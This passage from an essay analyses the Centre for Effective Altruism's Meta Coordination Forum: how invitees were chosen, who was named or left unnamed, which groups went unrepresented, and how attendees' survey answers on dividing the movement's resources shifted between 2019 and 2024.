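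Todd also acknowledged that if it is hard to work at an EA organization or attend its conferences without being a longtermist, highly engaged people will be longtermists almost by definition. So he also looked at users of the EA Forum website and staff of EA organizations, and found a similar pattern in both. The website's users are the better check, since nobody has to hire or admit them.

This does not answer Denise Melchin's objection in the comments that people who disagreed might have drifted away. Michael Plant thought from personal experience that departures explained more of the agreement than changes of mind did. Jonas Vollmer had the opposite impression and knew many more people who had become longtermists than people who had left because of longtermism. Melchin replied that some apparent converts might not be real ones. Melchin might have looked like a convert from the outside,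 but described being fairly agnostic and having put the community's preferences first.

The EA Survey offers some support for Vollmer. Rethink Charity, which ran it, found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% toward the long-term future. But the survey reached few of the people who had left, so it doesn't show how many left instead of changing their minds. David Moss, who helped Todd with the data, noted that the priorities of the website's users had been fairly stable since 2017, but thought people might have been leaving before then. Rethink Charity also warned against inferring too strong a link between involvement and choice of cause, because its statistical models explained at most about 15% of the variation.

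Todd's data are reasonable evidence against the claim that the forum's respondents were out of touch with the most committed members, but the complaint about selection was about who got to take part. In 2019, respondents wanted about a quarter of resources to go to near-term causes, yet only two of the 27 respondents at named organizations worked for an animal welfare group and none worked for a poverty group. The forum could therefore have left out the people who knew those causes best, even if those who attended thought the causes deserved money.

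Plant suggested that if representation was a problem, CEA could invite people who would make the forum more representative. Todd replied that he was not taking a position on how much representation mattered. He wanted people to pay more attention to the gap between the movement's core and its newer members.

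## Who was invited from 2020 onward

From 2023, CEA announced the forum in advance, explained how it had chosen invitees, and listed the attendees who agreed to be named. For 2020 to 2022, it published at most short descriptions of who came.

### 2020 to 2022

The Centre for Effective Altruism described the 30 people at the 2020 online meeting as "mostly leaders and experienced staff from established EA organizations". In a survey afterwards, 85% of respondents thought the meeting was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, compared with 93% the year before.

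CEA focused the 2021 meeting on helping attendees start ad hoc collaborations. In another post, CEA called it "a retreat for leaders in the EA meta space". This is narrower than the 2020 description, since an established EA organization could be a research institute or a charity evaluator. CEA may therefore have been choosing people for their meta work two years before it announced that it was.

Even less is known about the 2022 forum. One of the 2023 organizers thought it took place in July. In early 2023 CEA described another event, with about 160 attendees, as about three times the size of the 2022 forum, which implies that roughly 50 people attended the forum. There is no known account of how CEA chose the invitees in any of these three years.

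### How CEA chose the 2023 attendees

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the organizers of the next forum wrote that this had eroded trust within the movement and outside it. They described their announcement of the forum as part of an effort to be more open about CEA's events. CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) names 31 of the 43 people who planned to attend. The organizers also invited anyone in the community to answer a survey about the future of EA, its relationship with AI safety and possible reforms, and said the answers would inform the discussions.

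CEA's Partner Events team drew up the guest list in consultation with Claire Zabel and James Snowden, who both planned to attend. It also took suggestions from the first people it invited. Max Dalton and other senior figures advised on strategy. The team wanted a group "roughly representative of the meta work that is going on". The kinds of work it wanted to balance included effective giving (promoting donations to effective charities), promoting EA principles, and community building around existential risk.

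In 2019 CEA had looked for people who shaped the movement's overall direction, a standard outsiders could hardly check. The 2023 standard was easier to check because readers could compare the names with the meta work they knew about, and several did. But the announcement gave no figures for how much of each kind of work was being done. Asking early invitees for suggestions also probably did little to correct the bias toward the organizers' own networks that Dalton had acknowledged in 2019.

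CEA said it invited some people because they led meta organizations, or teams within them, and so had decision-making power or strategic influence. It invited others because they had useful expertise, or worked for an organization that CEA thought it valuable to learn from or cooperate with. CEA cautioned that the list of invitees was not a definitive list of EA leaders or key people in meta work.

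It also warned that an invitation was "not proof of trustworthiness", to make clear after FTX that an important role in the movement did not guarantee good character or the endorsement of others. A reader found this hard to reconcile with the organizers' hope that the meeting would build "well-calibrated trust". An organizer explained that attendees would learn when to trust each other by getting to know one another's motives and weaknesses. People who weren't there would not get that benefit, the organizer said, and shouldn't infer much from the guest list.

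### Who was missing in 2023

A co-leader of the Dutch national EA organization asked why so few people on the list ran local, national or university groups. Rob Gledhill, who headed CEA's groups team, could represent them to some extent, but the co-leader still thought CEA had missed an opportunity. An organizer replied that CEA had invited a few, including Anne Schulze and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, but wasn't sure it had struck the right balance.

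Neither example was very convincing. Schulze co-directed Effektiv Spenden, a German organization that raises money for effective charities, and the Dutch organizer did not consider this community building. Jeyapragasan had run the EA group at Stanford but had more recently worked at MIT and Harvard, mostly on building the field of AI safety. Jeyapragasan agreed this was quite different from running a city or national group.

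Another commenter, who ran a regional organization, sorted the named attendees by type of work. The list covered grantmaking, fundraising, events, education, career advice, community health and starting new charities. It also included people from Open Philanthropy, CEA, LessWrong and Effective Ventures, the legal parent of CEA and several other projects. But the commenter found nobody from a regional or professional organization, and only Jeyapragasan for university groups. Dozens of people now ran regional organizations professionally, many of them full time, and heard constantly from ordinary members. The commenter argued that even attendees who had once done similar work would be out of date, because the movement had changed so much within a year.

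A third commenter could identify only two named attendees with experience of community building outside the English-speaking world, though about 40% of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey lived in countries where English was not the main language. Commenters suggested letting regional leaders elect a representative, or choosing a few ordinary members at random. The organizers offered to circulate a written account of the regional leaders' views, but the leaders would not take part in the discussions.

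The other gap was in animal advocacy. A commenter counted only one attendee of 43 (about 2%), Lewis Bollard, who worked primarily on animals, and would have been surprised if animal work made up so little of all spending on meta work. The commenter named five organizations that might have sent someone, including Animal Charity Evaluators, which had a respondent in every forum survey from 2017 to 2019. The count may be too low because some of the 12 unnamed attendees may also have worked primarily on animals.

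Another commenter replied that hardly any attendees did meta work for a single cause, and that "many people doing AI safety meta work" had not been invited either. That is a reasonable defence if the forum was only for people whose work spanned several causes. But CEA had listed community building around existential risk among the work it wanted to represent, which is no broader than community building around animal welfare.

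### The 2024 criterion and the two lists

The next year, *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (OllieBase, 2024) described a meeting of people who led community-building organizations and projects. CEA still wanted a balance across meta work, but now prioritized people who could help develop and carry out strategies on the meeting's two themes, EA's brand and funding. CEA chose these themes partly because attendees considered them two of the movement's biggest challenges. Some attendees were specialists in one theme and did not lead a meta organization or team.

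Of the 31 names in the 2024 announcement, 14 had also been in the one for 2023.

| List | Names |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 (14) | Alexander Berger, Lewis Bollard, Max Daniel, Sim Dhaliwal, Sjir Hoeijmakers, Michelle Hutchinson, Arden Koehler, Amy Labenz, Will MacAskill, Zach Robinson, Nicole Ross, Anne Schulze, Julia Wise, Claire Zabel |
| 2023 only (17) | Nick Beckstead, Niel Bowerman, Max Dalton, Dewi Erwan, Rob Gledhill, Oliver Habryka, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Jan Kulveit, Chana Messinger, Caleb Parikh, Lincoln Quirk, Joey Savoie, Buddy Shah, James Snowden, Bastian Stern, Jonas Vollmer, Ben West |
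| 2024 only (17) | JP Addison, Melanie Basnak, Marcus Davis, Jacob Eliosoff, Bella Forristal, Luke Freeman, Devon Fritz, Patrick Gruban, Howie Lempel, Mike Levine, Jessica McCurdy, Kelsey Piper, Emma Richter, Eli Rose, George Rosenfeld, Karolina Sarek, JueYan Zhang |

More than half of the names changed between the 2023 and 2024 lists. The true turnover could have been lower, because someone might have attended both meetings but agreed to be named for only one. If everyone on the lists came, 12 of the 43 people expected in 2023 and 8 of the 39 who attended in 2024 were not named.

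CEA was consistently represented. At least seven people on the 2023 list had worked for CEA or soon would: Labenz, Wise, Dalton, Ross, Gledhill, Vollmer and Robinson. By the end of that year, CEA had announced Robinson as its next chief executive. Labenz, Wise and Dalton had selected the 2019 invitees, and Labenz and Wise were also on the 2024 list.

CEA may have acted on some of the complaints about local groups. Patrick, a commenter from EA Germany, had argued in 2023 that large national organizations could bring an additional perspective, and the Dutch organizer had suggested someone called Jessica to represent university groups. They were probably Patrick Gruban and Jessica McCurdy, who are both on the 2024 list.

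One longtime member of the movement was surprised by how many names on the 2024 list were unfamiliar, and could not recall any substantial contact with 30–50% of the people listed, even through their writing. CEA replied that it had not chosen people for their connections or history in the community. It thought newcomers could offer fresh perspectives and expertise that the movement's leaders had lacked. If so, a meeting's theme can change the guest list considerably, and the 2024 names are a poor guide to whom CEA would invite to a meeting on another theme.

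A commenter also objected to the presence of Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect section, which often covers subjects of interest to effective altruists. The commenter admired Piper's work but thought a working journalist should keep more distance from a meeting of decision-makers, and would have minded less if Piper had been a blogger. Piper was probably invited because of the theme of EA's brand, since few people in the movement knew more about the press. That expertise doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but publishing Piper's name allowed readers to take it into account.

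### The dispute over unnamed attendees

Letting attendees keep their names off the list drew objections in both years. In 2023 a commenter thought it wrong for people to direct important decisions "from the shadows", even if they preferred to. Others replied that publicity had fairly small benefits and that some attendees might have strong personal reasons to avoid it. For example, people doing direct work might lose the cooperation of outsiders if they were publicly linked to EA so soon after FTX. The commenter answered that such people could choose not to attend.

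When the argument resumed in 2024, a defender of the policy said that excluding people would not stop them from shaping the movement, because they had most of their influence elsewhere. The same person asked which of the movement's recent scandals a list of names would have prevented. Another commenter accepted that a list would have helped in few cases, but said it could help if the movement promoted some lifestyle choice while secretly hosting the owner of the largest company that profited from it. CEA thought some valuable attendees would not come if it insisted on naming them. It planned to explain the benefits of being named to people when they accepted their invitations.

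The secrecy made complaints about the balance of the group impossible to settle, even if every unnamed attendee had good reasons for it. In the 2023 exchange about local organizers, CEA said that one or two more people with the right experience had either been unable to come or preferred not to be listed. The Dutch organizer acknowledged that the 12 unnamed people might include perfect examples of such people, but had no way to find out.

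### The separate meeting on existential risk

CEA could also invite people who worked on AI safety to a different event. In *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, CEA announced an invitation-only meeting of about 160 professionals for the week after that year's EA Global conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. "Existential security" here means reducing existential risks, and the attendees included people who worked directly on those risks and people who supported that work, such as grantmakers. The Partner Events team organized the summit and, later that year, the forum.

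A committee of eight advisers chose some of CEA's invitees to the summit for their work and for how helpful they might be to other attendees. CEA also asked about 25 people to recommend lesser-known people in their networks. It had found from earlier coordination forums and similar events that the people who benefited most were often those with fewer connections to the core of the community. The forum's 2023 announcement described no comparable effort to find lesser-known people.

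The same team supported Wim van der Schoot in running the 2023 AI Security Forum, a smaller event in Las Vegas for information security specialists. CEA was also planning a separate event for the effective giving community.

The summit probably helps explain why many people who built the field of AI safety weren't at the forum in 2023, though CEA did not give this as a reason. Because of the summit, the forum's guest list also understates how much attention CEA gave to existential risk when it brought people together. In 2023, about four times as many people had places at the summit as at the forum.

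The summit took place again in 2026, and people disputed its guest list too. The organizers published a survey of 59 attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. A commenter then objected that the event had selected people who shared one cluster of views, which the commenter thought accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. An organizer agreed that the event selected for such views. Another commenter listed five other schools of thought, including those around MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee thought two or three of the five had been decently represented.

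### How respondents would divide the movement's resources

The forum's surveys offer indirect evidence about its makeup. In 2019, 2023 and 2024, respondents said what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each cause over the next five years. The table gives their average answers. The last row leaves out meta work and anything else that respondents did not assign to the long term or the near term.

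| | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the survey | 33 | 41 | 25 |
| Existential risk | – | 65.4% | – |
| All long-term causes | 54.3% | 74.2% | 45.2% |
| AI | about 30% | 46.6% | 26.8% |
| Near-term causes (people and animals) | 23.5% | 25.9% | 46.4% |
| Meta work | 20.3% | – | – |
| Long-term share of long-term and near-term causes | 70% | 74% | 49% |

Changes in the questions may explain some of the large swing toward existential risk in 2023 and back again in 2024 in the published figures. In 2019 respondents could assign resources to building the community and to research on comparing causes, and CEA counted both as meta work. In 2023 they said what the movement's work should be "in service of", so someone who wanted more student groups to recruit AI safety researchers would presumably have put that money under AI. A separate question asked how to divide resources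 between direct and meta work. The 65.4% also excluded efforts to improve the long-term future other than by reducing existential risk, which received another 8.8%.

In the 2024 survey, the 45.2% comes from a question about broad areas, and the 26.8% for AI comes from a question about specific causes. The second question mentioned only financial resources and had a separate category for building EA and related communities, which received 10.2%.

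Excluding meta work makes the years somewhat easier to compare. Without it, the long-term share hardly changed between 2019 and 2023, while AI's share rose from roughly 40% to 47%. This is modest evidence that the people CEA invited, or their beliefs, shifted toward AI as the technology advanced quickly. A much bigger change came in 2024, when respondents divided resources almost equally between long-term and near-term causes.

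Rethink Priorities, which ran the 2024 survey, compared its results on specific causes with those from 2019. AI safety received a similar share in both years. Global health's share rose from 10.9% to about 16% and farm animal welfare's from 9.5% to about 15%, while the share for research comparing causes fell from 9.4% to 5.5%.

The guest list could explain some of this. Rethink Priorities noted that CEA had selected the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding, and that they might not be representative of the movement's decision-makers. Its most explicit warning was about a different question. Agreement that "we should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas" fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale between 2023 and 2024. The drop was statistically significant, but Rethink Priorities cautioned that it might reflect a change in invitees rather than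 in decision-makers' attitudes.

The same caution applies to the division of resources. Fundraisers who appeal to the general public may well favor global health and animal welfare more than people who build the field of AI safety do. Only 25 of the 39 attendees answered in 2024, and the share of resources they gave to longtermist work ranged from about 25% to 80%. They had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two said afterwards that they had felt rushed. Comparing the answers of people who took part in both years would help separate changes of mind from changes in the guest list.

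Respondents in both years also wanted AI safety to become more independent of effective altruism. They tended to agree that the field should include many more people who were not effective altruists, and that top universities should have separate student groups for the two. CEA's separate meetings fit this preference, but they also make attendance at the forum a less complete record of the movement's leadership, because someone influential in AI safety could have no reason to attend.

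### 2025 and 2026

CEA is not known to have published an announcement, a list of names or any selection criteria for the forum in 2025 or 2026. The memos that attendees posted in September 2025 are the only sign of that year's meeting, and there is no similar sign of a 2026 meeting. When CEA began writing about its invitation-only events in early 2023, it said it was not committing to publish detailed information about every one.
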